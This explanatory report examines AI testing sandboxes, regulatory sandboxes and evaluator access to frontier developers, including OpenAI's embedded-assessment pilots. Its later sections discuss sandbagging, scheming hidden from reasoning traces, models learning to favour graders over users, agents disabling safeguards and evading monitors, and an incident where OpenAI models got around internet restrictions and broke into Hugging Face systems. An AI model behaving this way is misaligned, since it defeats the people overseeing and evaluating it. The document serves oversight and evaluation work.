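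The plan has shrunk. In 2024 Anderson spoke of 32 candidate sites, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI floats draft framework to certify AI assurance labs*. By October 2025 CHAI had certified two providers, BeeKeeperAI and Citadel AI, and expected to add more. They offer a voluntary test, which a hospital can ask a developer to take before buying its product. By that time O'Neill and Makary had said the department would not let CHAI act as an unofficial regulator, although some federal technical staff still worked with it.

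A laboratory that competes with the developer has a reason to judge the product harshly, or to learn more about it than the test requires. In Singapore, the main risk is that the tester will be too lenient, because it would like the deployer as a customer.

### Conflicts in the sandbox's design

Singapore's hosts openly want organisations to adopt AI. The first aim the AI Verify Foundation lists for the sandbox is to reduce testing-related barriers to adoption. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reported that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the objective of the agency's October 2026 measures was "to help organisations adopt AI with greater confidence". Promoting adoption is often compatible with honest testing, because a well-tested application is less likely to embarrass its owner. The two conflict when an organisation should abandon its application, and a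 host that measures success by adoption has little reason to publicise such cases.

Testers join the sandboxes to find business. The hosts offer them introductions to potential customers and a chance to demonstrate their methods, and acknowledge that some will use the sandbox "to drive commercial outcomes". A firm that hopes for repeat work has a reason to soften how it reports bad results. This problem is common to all testing that the client pays for.

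Sandbox hosts also help testing firms win customers. Through its *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, the AI Verify Foundation checks a firm's technical skill, finances, track record and capacity to do the work, and asks for a commitment to doing business in Singapore. The published criteria don't cover conflicts of interest, which even CHAI's draft did. The first five accredited firms were AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which were also testers in the 2025 pilot. Resaro is also a premier member of the foundation, alongside Google and Microsoft. These ties don't show that the foundation favoured anyone, since experienced firms would be expected to qualify first. But requiring firms to disclose them would take little effort.

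Participants have the most control over the testing. In the pilot, each deployer named the risks that mattered most to it, and the partners then tested only some of them. Deployers usually know their business best, and testing everything would have taken far longer than the pilot allowed. But a deployer that names the risks can also steer the tester away from a weakness it suspects. Five of the 17 organisations intended to supply their applications to business clients, so they wanted to sell the applications as well as improve them. For them, a published case study about careful testing is good advertising even if the test went badly.

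IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the pilot's results, so nobody outside the pairs can say how many of the 17 applications met their own thresholds, or how many deployers fixed what the testers found. Selective reporting of scores is a familiar problem in AI, but the pilot published none. There is no public evidence that any tester softened a finding, though there could hardly be any while the results are private.

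### The case for a voluntary programme

The hosts' best defence of private testing is that organisations might otherwise not test at all. Singapore does not require these organisations to join the sandbox, and a company might well stay away if its failures could be published or shown to its regulator. Confidentiality also makes it easier for a deployer to give the tester real data and admit its concerns.

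In *Opening Keynote by SMS Tan Kiat How at ATxSummit Day 2*, Tan, a minister in Singapore's government, noted that more than 30 companies had joined within a few months. Tan took this as a sign that businesses want to get AI adoption right, because customers who distrust a company's AI will hesitate to use it. Nearly half of those companies were testing firms with services to sell, so the figure is less impressive than it sounds. It also doesn't show what the other 17 would have done if they hadn't joined. Changi General Hospital, for example, was already evaluating its application before it joined.

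The hospital still got a better test, and this may be the programme's main benefit. Smaller companies probably gain more. IMDA gives the example of CREX, a start-up that uses AI to estimate hotels' carbon emissions. CREX took part in a different programme, run by Meta, and did not know how to start identifying risks. With guidance from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte, it decided that its main concern was wrong emissions figures and designed its later tests to check for them.

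The hosts could learn much more about whether the sandbox works without giving up confidentiality. Each tester and deployer pair could write down its pass marks before testing, then privately tell the foundation how many trials it ran, how many failed and what the deployer changed. The foundation could publish totals for every twenty or thirty applications without naming anyone. If many applications failed at first and passed after repairs, that would be far better evidence that the programme works than the number of companies that joined.

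## Sandboxes run by regulators

In a regulatory sandbox, the regulator runs the trial. It chooses the participants, agrees with each one on what to test, and can stop the work. Companies in Singapore's assurance sandbox, by contrast, can refuse to let a regulator observe.

Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a research note for the European Parliament, traces regulatory sandboxes to British financial regulation in 2016. The idea has since spread to AI. The Datasphere Initiative's *Bridging governance and growth* (2026) reports 90 AI sandboxes in 39 countries by July 2026, 46 of them regulatory.

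### From application to exit report

A company first tells the regulator what its product does and which legal problem it needs to solve. Utah, for instance, asks applicants to say who would use the product and which state rule is an obstacle, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the regulator is interested, the two sides agree on a written plan that limits what the company may try and lists the safeguards it must use.

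The company then tests its product while the regulator supervises and advises. An exit report records what the company did, what happened and what both sides learned. *AI regulatory sandboxes*, from the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator for networks such as telecoms and energy, explains that this should help products reach the market faster.

Regulators offer different amounts of relief from the rules. The British medicines regulator examines how devices perform under the existing rules, the EU protects participants from some fines, and Utah can set a rule aside for a limited time. The more relief a company gets, the more its customers depend on the regulator's supervision, because those customers have lost one of their ordinary protections.

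### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox, either its own or one it shares with other states. Companies join voluntarily. The sandboxes serve companies that build AI systems, so an organisation that only buys them normally has to join through its supplier.

Suppose a company enters a sandbox with software that ranks job applicants. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 57*, the authorities may not fine it for breaching the AI Act as long as it keeps to the agreed plan and follows their guidance in good faith. Even then, it remains liable for damage that the trial causes to third parties, so an applicant harmed by the software can still seek compensation under ordinary liability law. According to the compliance site Blue Note Logic, the authorities can also suspend the testing, or the company's participation, if no measure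 would effectively reduce a risk.

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended the deadline to 2 August 2027. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

The same amendment postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. If a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, the company with the hiring software will have only four months to apply for a place, agree on a plan, run a trial and fix any problems before the requirements take effect.

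Most countries were far from ready when the EU agreed to the delay. In *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, Ahern (2025) identified problems with the authorities' capacity, with coordination between them, and with making the sandboxes attractive to companies. By Ahern's count from August 2025, as reported by Marcelin, only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were building one, four had said they intended to, and 16 had announced no plans. Spain's sandbox began with 12 high-risk systems. In December 2025, the Spanish authority published compliance guidelines that drew on this experience and that companies outside the sandbox could also use.

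The European Commission must also adopt common rules for all the sandboxes. Article 58 of the EU AI Act lists what the rules have to cover, including who may enter, how authorities monitor participants, and what goes into the plan and exit report. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026.

The Omnibus also allows, but doesn't require, the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox. This would cover systems the Office supervises directly, mainly those whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. Small and medium-sized companies would get priority, although few of them train such models or run such platforms.

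Companies may have less reason to join a sandbox than the Act's drafters expected. The Omnibus lets more of them test high-risk systems in real conditions outside one. A company that takes this route gives up the sandbox's protection from fines but avoids months of discussion with a regulator.

### The Financial Conduct Authority and its technical partner

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, runs two schemes for AI. Its Supercharged Sandbox is for early experiments, while AI Live Testing is for systems that are nearly ready for customers or already used by them. According to *Live Updates*, a site that tracks regulatory changes, participants in Live Testing first discuss the system with the FCA, then check their framework for evaluating it, and then test the system itself.

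The FCA planned cohorts of about five to ten firms (*FS25/5*, 2025). The first began in October 2025 and included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. Their projects included tools for resolving debts and handling complaints. The second began testing in April 2026 with eight firms, including Barclays, Lloyds and the payments company GoCardless. Retail Banker International (2026) reported that these trials involve real customers and that the systems include AI agents that make payments.

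Participants get guidance from the FCA and its technical partner, Advai, a company that tests AI systems, according to Digital Watch's *FCA launches AI Live Testing for UK financial firms*. A regulator with few AI specialists can offer much better advice with such a partner. But the partner, like the testers in Singapore, also meets potential customers. If it advises a bank on how to evaluate a system, it also has some reason to judge that evaluation favourably. The Datasphere Initiative found that technology companies supply AI sandboxes with computing power, data and testing software, and sometimes run them. A regulator could limit the conflict by disclosing the partner's other clients and barring it from selling to participants for a time.

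It is too early to say whether Live Testing makes financial AI safer. The FCA (2026) expects to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, after the second cohort finishes. It also promised a report on good and poor practice by the end of 2026, which could help the many firms that did not take part.

### The AI Airlock

Through its AI Airlock, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) works with companies that make AI medical devices to find out where the current rules work and where they need changing. MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers four case studies from a pilot that ran from April 2024 to March 2025. A second phase with seven technologies, including one for clinical note-taking, ended in March 2026, according to MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026).

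The pilot's main lessons concerned regulation. Hospital Management reports that the pilot showed a need to reduce AI-specific errors, for example by tying a model's answers to validated clinical data. It also showed a need to keep monitoring devices after launch for changes in performance and for users who trust them too much. The second phase examined how a company might agree in advance with the regulator on changes to its device, which matters for AI because companies update their models often.

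Readers should be more careful with the case studies' conclusions about individual products. According to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, the agency helped frame the questions and advised on how to test, but the companies did all the testing and analysis. The pilot's independent evaluation covered the programme, not the devices. So the Airlock improves the design of a company's own tests and brings them to a wider audience, but it doesn't provide a third-party evaluator.

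### Utah's acne pilot

On 5 October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began letting an AI system prescribe acne treatments to adults in Utah. A patient pays $4.99 a month, answers a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the system produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription, according to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026).

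Utah normally requires a licence to practise medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax such a rule for a single company, but only if the agency responsible for the rule agrees. The state's Division of Professional Licensing is responsible for this one, and it also signed the office's contract with Nolla, the *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026). The contract lasts 12 months and leaves all other laws in force. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for physical or medical harm that the system's outputs cause.

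The system may prescribe only certain creams and other treatments for the skin. It must turn away or refer to a physician anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or who has severe acne. Physicians check its work in three stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians check | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
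| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or referral | None announced |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the system and the physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. It must also show that the system never missed a condition that should make it stop. If a severe adverse event occurs later, Nolla has to report it within 24 hours and go back to having physicians review every prescription.

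This is a sensible way to begin, because physicians can catch the system's early mistakes before they reach patients. The numbers are weaker evidence that the later stages are safe. If physicians agreed with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the system's long-run rate of disagreement could plausibly be as high as 11%. If 500 patients had no serious adverse events, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 170, at 95% confidence. The risk from acne creams is probably much lower than that, which is a good reason to start with acne, but regulators shouldn't use the same thresholds for a more dangerous drug.

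Agreement with physicians is also an imperfect measure of whether a prescription is right. Two good physicians may choose different creams for the same patient, so some disagreement is harmless. But a physician who sees the system's recommendation first may approve a treatment they would not have chosen. Utah could check this by having physicians examine some patients' photographs and answers before seeing the system's recommendation.

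It also matters whether these physicians are independent of Nolla. The Office of AI Policy describes the two reviewers in the first stage as independent. Nolla says they review each prescription independently, which could mean only that they don't consult each other. If Nolla pays them, they are checking a product whose success their employer depends on. Utah also plans to have outside auditing firms and academic health organisations examine anonymised records and try to get past the system's safeguards.

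The monthly sample will be good at finding common mistakes but will often miss rare ones. If the system wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and ten were wrong, a random 10% sample would miss all ten about a third of the time. Reports of side effects would reveal some of the missed errors, but not those where the patient's acne just failed to improve on the wrong treatment. The third stage can't start before 28 December 2026, given the minimum lengths of the first two.

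### What happened to firms in financial sandboxes

Financial sandboxes are older than AI sandboxes, so researchers could follow the firms that went through them. The best-known study is *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. It examined the FCA's original sandbox, where start-ups could try financial products on a limited set of customers. Because firms entered at different times, the study could separate the effect of entry from general changes in the market.

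*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), the version published in a finance journal, reports that firms raised 15% more capital after entering the sandbox and that their probability of raising capital rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive, and they patented more. There were signs that investors had better information about these firms and that the firms faced lower regulatory costs.

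This is good evidence that the sandbox helped start-ups, which was one of its purposes, but not that their products were safe. Investors make money when a product sells, and an unsuitable loan can sell well for years while borrowers bear the losses. The lower regulatory costs are also ambiguous, because a firm saves money whether the regulator explains a rule clearly or enforces it less strictly. A sandbox that admitted almost anyone might raise start-ups' funding just as much, at least until investors noticed.

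To measure safety, researchers would have to compare what happened to customers, such as complaints, losses and compensation payments, at firms that went through the sandbox and at similar firms that didn't. For Utah's pilot, they could compare how often patients got a wrong or harmful treatment from Nolla and from ordinary clinics. Regulators are well placed to collect these figures, and could require firms to report them as a condition of entry.

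### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. A sandbox creates conditions for this even if nobody behaves improperly. Officials work closely with a few companies for months and come to see problems as the companies do. They have also put their reputations behind the programme, so a participant's failure embarrasses them.

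The AI Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion in the sandboxes to support innovation. Marcelin also warns that companies may choose the country with the least stringent sandbox, which gives an authority that wants participants a reason to be lenient. The Commission's common rules are supposed to prevent this, but they can't equalise the number of skilled staff in each country, and an authority without specialists may be lenient because it doesn't notice problems.

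Utah's main safeguard is to involve more than one body, and an earlier pilot tested how well this works. In January 2026 the state agreed to let the company Doctronic use AI to renew existing prescriptions. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which helps oversee the state's physicians, complained in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy reported that the Office of AI Policy refused to suspend the pilot and said Doctronic was "operating safely at the standard of care".

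The office had a clear conflict of interest, because it was judging a pilot that it had approved itself. Its judgement could nonetheless be right, since physicians were still reviewing the renewals at that stage. The board also has an interest in the outcome, because it represents a profession whose work the AI might replace.

The office has since changed how it works. The board now has a working group that sees proposals before approval, and its members helped plan the acne pilot. The office also raised the threshold Doctronic must meet to reduce physician review, from 250 filled prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. Two drugs came off Doctronic's approved list. The office hasn't attributed these changes to the board's letter, but they go in the direction the board wanted.

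Publication may be the stronger safeguard, because it doesn't depend on which bodies the office chooses to consult. Utah publishes each agreement, and the office must report its findings to the legislature every year. Outsiders can see what a company promised and ask whether it delivered. They would learn more if the office also published the monthly figures on disagreements and side effects.

### Unequal access

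Most applicants don't get in. The Airlock accepted four of 36 in its pilot and seven of 51 in its second phase, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026). The successful companies get months of advice from the people who will interpret the rules, while their competitors have to work out how the rules apply without it. Large firms can more easily spare the staff to apply, and big banks are prominent in both of the FCA's cohorts.

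The EU opens its sandboxes to any company that meets the selection criteria and includes special measures for small firms. This makes access fairer, but a sandbox with room for a dozen systems will still turn most companies away if many apply. Regulators can best protect those companies by promptly publishing the advice they gave participants, with trade secrets removed. Spain's guidelines and the MHRA's reports already do some of this, and publishing costs much less than admitting more companies.

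### Admission as an endorsement

A company accepted into a sandbox can tell investors and customers that a regulator chose it. The Datasphere Initiative notes that start-ups can use acceptance as outside validation, which makes them more attractive to investors. The FCA study is consistent with this. But a regulator may admit a product precisely because nobody knows whether it is safe.

Utah tries to prevent the misunderstanding by contract. Its agreement with Nolla disclaims any endorsement or approval by the state and forbids advertising that implies one. But it allows factual statements, which can have much the same effect. Nolla announced that its pilot was the first in the country in which a state regulator had authorised AI to issue initial prescriptions. Many patients will take that as a recommendation. The state could require Nolla to disclose, wherever it mentions the authorisation,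 that the pilot is an experiment, what stage it has reached, and how often physicians have disagreed with the system.

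## What evaluators are allowed to see

A regulator can make disclosure a condition of entering its sandbox. Evaluators of frontier models usually have no such power, so they see only what the developer agrees to show them. If the developer shows them too little, even skilled evaluators can't check some of its claims.

### What evaluators can test at each level of access

Suppose a developer claims that its model can't help a novice grow a dangerous virus. An evaluator with black-box access asks for help in a thousand different ways, and the model refuses every time. This is decent evidence that the safeguards work against such requests, but the model may still contain the information needed to grow the virus. Black-box access is better suited to testing how a finished product behaves in ordinary use, which is usually what a deployer cares about.

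To learn what a model is capable of, evaluators need a version without safeguards. Developers can produce a "helpful-only" version by training the model to answer every request, including harmful ones. When outsiders tested GPT-5 for dangerous biological and cyber skills, OpenAI let them use versions with and without safeguards. If only the version without safeguards gives good instructions for causing harm, the safeguards are all that protects the public, and evaluators should spend their time trying to break them. If neither version does, the developer has a much stronger case that the model is safe, because an attacker who defeats the safeguards will gain little.

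*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants outside assessors to have "grey box access" when they attack the safeguards. In computer security, a grey-box tester knows part of how the defences work. A tester who can see which of several filters blocked a request can concentrate on getting past that one, as a determined attacker might eventually learn to do.

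A helpful-only model that scores badly may lack the ability, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Evaluators can get help telling the difference from reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer and that users often see only in summary. OpenAI gave several of GPT-5's outside testers the raw traces so that they could look for sandbagging and scheming that the answers might not reveal. A trace in which the model plans to fail the test is strong evidence of sandbagging. A clean trace is weaker evidence of honest effort, because a model can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, and it may have learned to leave out suspicious plans if the developer penalised it for writing them during training. An evaluator who relies on the traces therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model.

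Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and evaluators can use them to find out when a behaviour first appeared. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader rewards the model's better attempts at a task. They found that, as this stage went on, models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions. An evaluator with only the finished model might have noticed this preference but could not have seen it grow. Evaluators who can see when it grew might then use the training records to find out which rewards encouraged it.

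Evaluators cannot check some claims about a company by testing its models. If a developer says that it monitors every AI agent working on its internal systems, for example, the evaluator needs a list of the agents, the monitoring records, and a conversation with someone who knows what the list leaves out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies provided their most capable internal models, the raw reasoning traces, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically rather than at each product launch.

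Documents and interviews still come from the company under assessment, and its staff can't disclose weaknesses they don't know about. An evaluator can learn more by testing the systems directly, as METR did in March when it red-teamed Anthropic's monitoring software.

Even an evaluator with access to every record can't read them all. Suppose a company's agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year and try to disable a safeguard in 100 of them. An evaluator who reads 10,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 1% chance of finding even one attempt. Reading only the transcripts that the company's monitor flagged would be quicker, but it would miss whatever the monitor missed. To check a claim that the agents never attempted sabotage, the evaluator has to test the monitor as well as read its output.

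Testers of ordinary applications usually can't see the underlying model's training records, because another company holds them. A hospital, for example, can show a tester its instructions to the model, the patient records the application retrieved and the application's intermediate steps. From these, the tester can find out that the application misreads certain reports, but may never learn why.

### The 2024 case against black-box audits

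The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues released in January 2024. At the time, outside audits of leading models relied mainly on black-box access. Casper later worked on the Belfer Center's count of company responses.

Casper and colleagues described two alternatives. With white-box access, an auditor can work with the model's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. The auditor can then calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a forbidden answer, instead of guessing. White-box access also lets the auditor retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities, or examine its internal activity as it runs. "Outside-the-box" access covers the material around the model, such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's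 own test results, which an auditor can use to decide where to look.

They also answered the objection that this would be too risky. A developer could let auditors run white-box tools through a remote connection without handing over the weights, or have them work in a secure room on its premises, and contracts could back up either arrangement. Their other main recommendation was that auditors disclose what access they had, because a finding of "no serious problems" means much less after black-box testing than after an examination of the model's internals.

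The argument has held up well, though the paper came out before companies had many AI agents working on their own systems and covers that risk less than a similar paper would today. Developers have accepted part of the argument. As of November 2025, OpenAI still gave assessors models intended for the public as a default, with deeper access when an evaluation required it. This policy is sensible but limited, because OpenAI decided what the evaluation required.

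### The pledges of September 2026

METR worked inside two developers before their chief executives publicly promised such access. It first did so in its March exercise at Anthropic. Then, in July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated an incident at OpenAI. During internal testing, OpenAI's models had got around restrictions on internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

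Working on a developer's premises doesn't guarantee evaluators deep access or enough time to use it. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they also had so much material that they delegated a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

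According to Apollo Research, leaders of several AI companies called in September for slower frontier development, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators and promised an ongoing arrangement. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

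These were public statements, not contracts, and "employee-like" could mean almost anything because companies restrict what their own employees see. An engineer who works on billing may know no more about how an unreleased model was trained than a well-informed outsider.

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum proposed a more precise meaning in an open letter, which more than 100 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

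1. Evaluators should be independent of the companies and keep editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another and with the company's employees.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access, and able to speak directly to the company's board. Companies should be able to redact only narrow categories of information, for a limited time.
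4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, whether through lawsuits or through the loss of funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff. Exceptions should protect the data of customers and other third parties.

The fifth condition addresses the ambiguity in Altman's phrase. The signatories compare the evaluator with a senior employee who carries out similar risk assessments, and ask for access to the same systems, data, tools and physical spaces. Anyone can then ask what the company's own assessor would have used to answer the same question. Several signatories, including Transluce's chief executive, run evaluation organisations, so they stand to gain from more embedding. That is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, but the comparison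 with an employee is sound regardless of who proposes it.

### A fuller design for embedded assessment

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* uses nearly the same comparison and recommends that evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer has a specific reason to refuse, which it should share with them. Evaluators need this flexibility because they can't know at the start what they will need to see. An odd entry in a monitoring log might lead them to the training data, and from there to an engineer who changed it. If they have to negotiate access at each step, a short assessment may end before they reach the engineer.

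The paper proposes starting with three subjects, all of which concern the company's own use of AI:

- whether the company's monitors cover all the important work its agents do, and whether staff act on the warnings
- what restrictions the company places on those agents, and whether the agents can get around them
- whether models behave as intended throughout their development, and whether today's training methods will still work on more capable models

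The case for embedding evaluators in the company is strongest here because an outsider with only remote access to the model has no good way to examine the company's monitors and permissions.

The paper also recommends continuous assessment, with extra investigations after serious incidents. Developers change their models and safeguards so often that a good report can go out of date within months. Where continuous work isn't yet feasible, the paper accepts periodic reviews as a temporary substitute. It also lists unannounced assessments among the options. These would show ordinary practice better than scheduled assessments, which a company could prepare for, but few developers are likely to volunteer for them.

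The law gives on-site inspectors in nuclear power, banking and meat production rights of entry, but an embedded AI evaluator needs the company's permission. A company that dislikes the evaluator's questions can end the arrangement or decline to renew it. The paper therefore recommends that both sides agree on access, legal protections and information handling before work begins.

Embedding also has drawbacks. The developer's engineers have to spend time explaining their systems, and the evaluator's staff have less time for other tests. Evaluators who spend months in a developer's office may also come to share the developer's assumptions, as officials in a regulatory sandbox may. Using several organisations and rotating their staff would reduce this risk.

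### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer.

| Assessor | What it will examine | What OpenAI agreed to open |
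|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data and records, test results, monitoring systems, and researchers who can give context |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, and monitoring records for that run |
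| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, with raw reasoning traces; selected tests, past transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Model internals, which Goodfire analyses on its own platform |

Apollo planned to send six people for four months. Its questions come from Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published a few weeks earlier. The paper argues that a developer needs to be confident of four things to continue safely: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers, that strong tests found no tendency to do so, that models never attempted it during internal use, and that monitors would detect the reasoning behind any attempt. OpenAI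 adopted close versions of these as the claims for Apollo to assess, in two stages.

METR got a narrower subject, the chosen training run, but within that run and the agreed access it can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This freedom is valuable because METR is looking for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed, which OpenAI can't specify in advance. OpenAI and METR have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors.

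Goodfire's work, by contrast, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked a lot like contract work. In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, it would mostly count as supplementation. The work may well make the models safer, but customers shouldn't treat it as a check on OpenAI's claims.

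Transluce has described its conditions in the most detail. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff were to work on site for six weeks from early December. They can examine OpenAI's tests and run some of their own. They can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

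OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's embedded team beforehand, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable before giving someone access to an unreleased model. But a company could also use them to keep out a persistent critic, and outsiders would find it hard to tell. Transluce could make this easier to detect by reporting how many people OpenAI turned down and on which of the three grounds, without naming anyone.

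If the two organisations disagree about access or other conditions, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the matter to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, through which the board of the OpenAI Foundation exercises independent oversight. If the first route fails, it can also approach the committee directly, which matters when the executives are the ones refusing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had suggested this same committee as a place to take serious concerns. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and Transluce has no outside arbitrator. A dispute that took two weeks to settle would also use up a third of the pilot.

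### How the pilots compare with "employee-like access"

Transluce itself wrote that its access was "not comparable" to that of an employee. OpenAI said the pilots fulfilled commitments it had made under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz noticed that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge. Critics complained mainly about scope, contact with staff and internal messages.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had "very narrow scopes". A narrow scope is not always a fault, because a small team can learn more from a month spent on one training run than from a quick look at ten. The danger is that the developer chooses the run and readers then apply the findings to all its models. OpenAI's choice of its largest reinforcement learning run for METR is reassuring, because a company that wanted an easy result could have picked something less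 important.

Von Arx also said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo is one of them, but it can only talk to people OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This may deter the people an evaluator would most like to hear from, such as an engineer who thinks a monitor has a serious gap but doesn't want to say so once the company knows about the conversation. Apollo also needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees tell it.

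None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. Official documents tend to record what a team decided, while messages may show who objected and whether anyone followed the decision. An assessor might find a policy requiring staff to investigate every warning within a day, and then messages in which they agree to ignore most warnings. Slack also contains personal matters, legal advice and customers' information, so OpenAI has good reasons not to open all of it. It could instead give assessors access to the channels of the teams they are assessing, with exceptions for sensitive material.

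Firings at OpenAI may have made honest conversations harder. In October the company dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Their open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, says the dismissals made former colleagues afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal, and they can't speak for everyone who stayed. Still, an approved employee who fears for their job may be of little use to an evaluator.

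OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, wrote that the assessors would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use.

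The industry has no settled standard, as OpenAI says, but the AI Evaluator Forum had published its minimum conditions two months before the pilots, and Altman had set a standard of his own. A better defence of the pilots is that starting small lets both sides learn how to handle sensitive material before they try something larger. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but they haven't settled the details. If that happens, the November restrictions will look like a cautious beginning. Korbak expected otherwise, and called Altman's promise an "overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to retreat from quietly.

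Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners for useful work, but he thought the pilots didn't meet Altman's commitment. This seems fair. The pilots are a considerable improvement on the usual few weeks of testing through a remote connection, but evaluators still see much less than an OpenAI employee doing the same job could.

### Apollo's dispute with OpenAI

The disagreement became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of Apollo's assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, said this mischaracterised the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He was also disappointed by an attempt to influence the decision during discussions, according to *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026).

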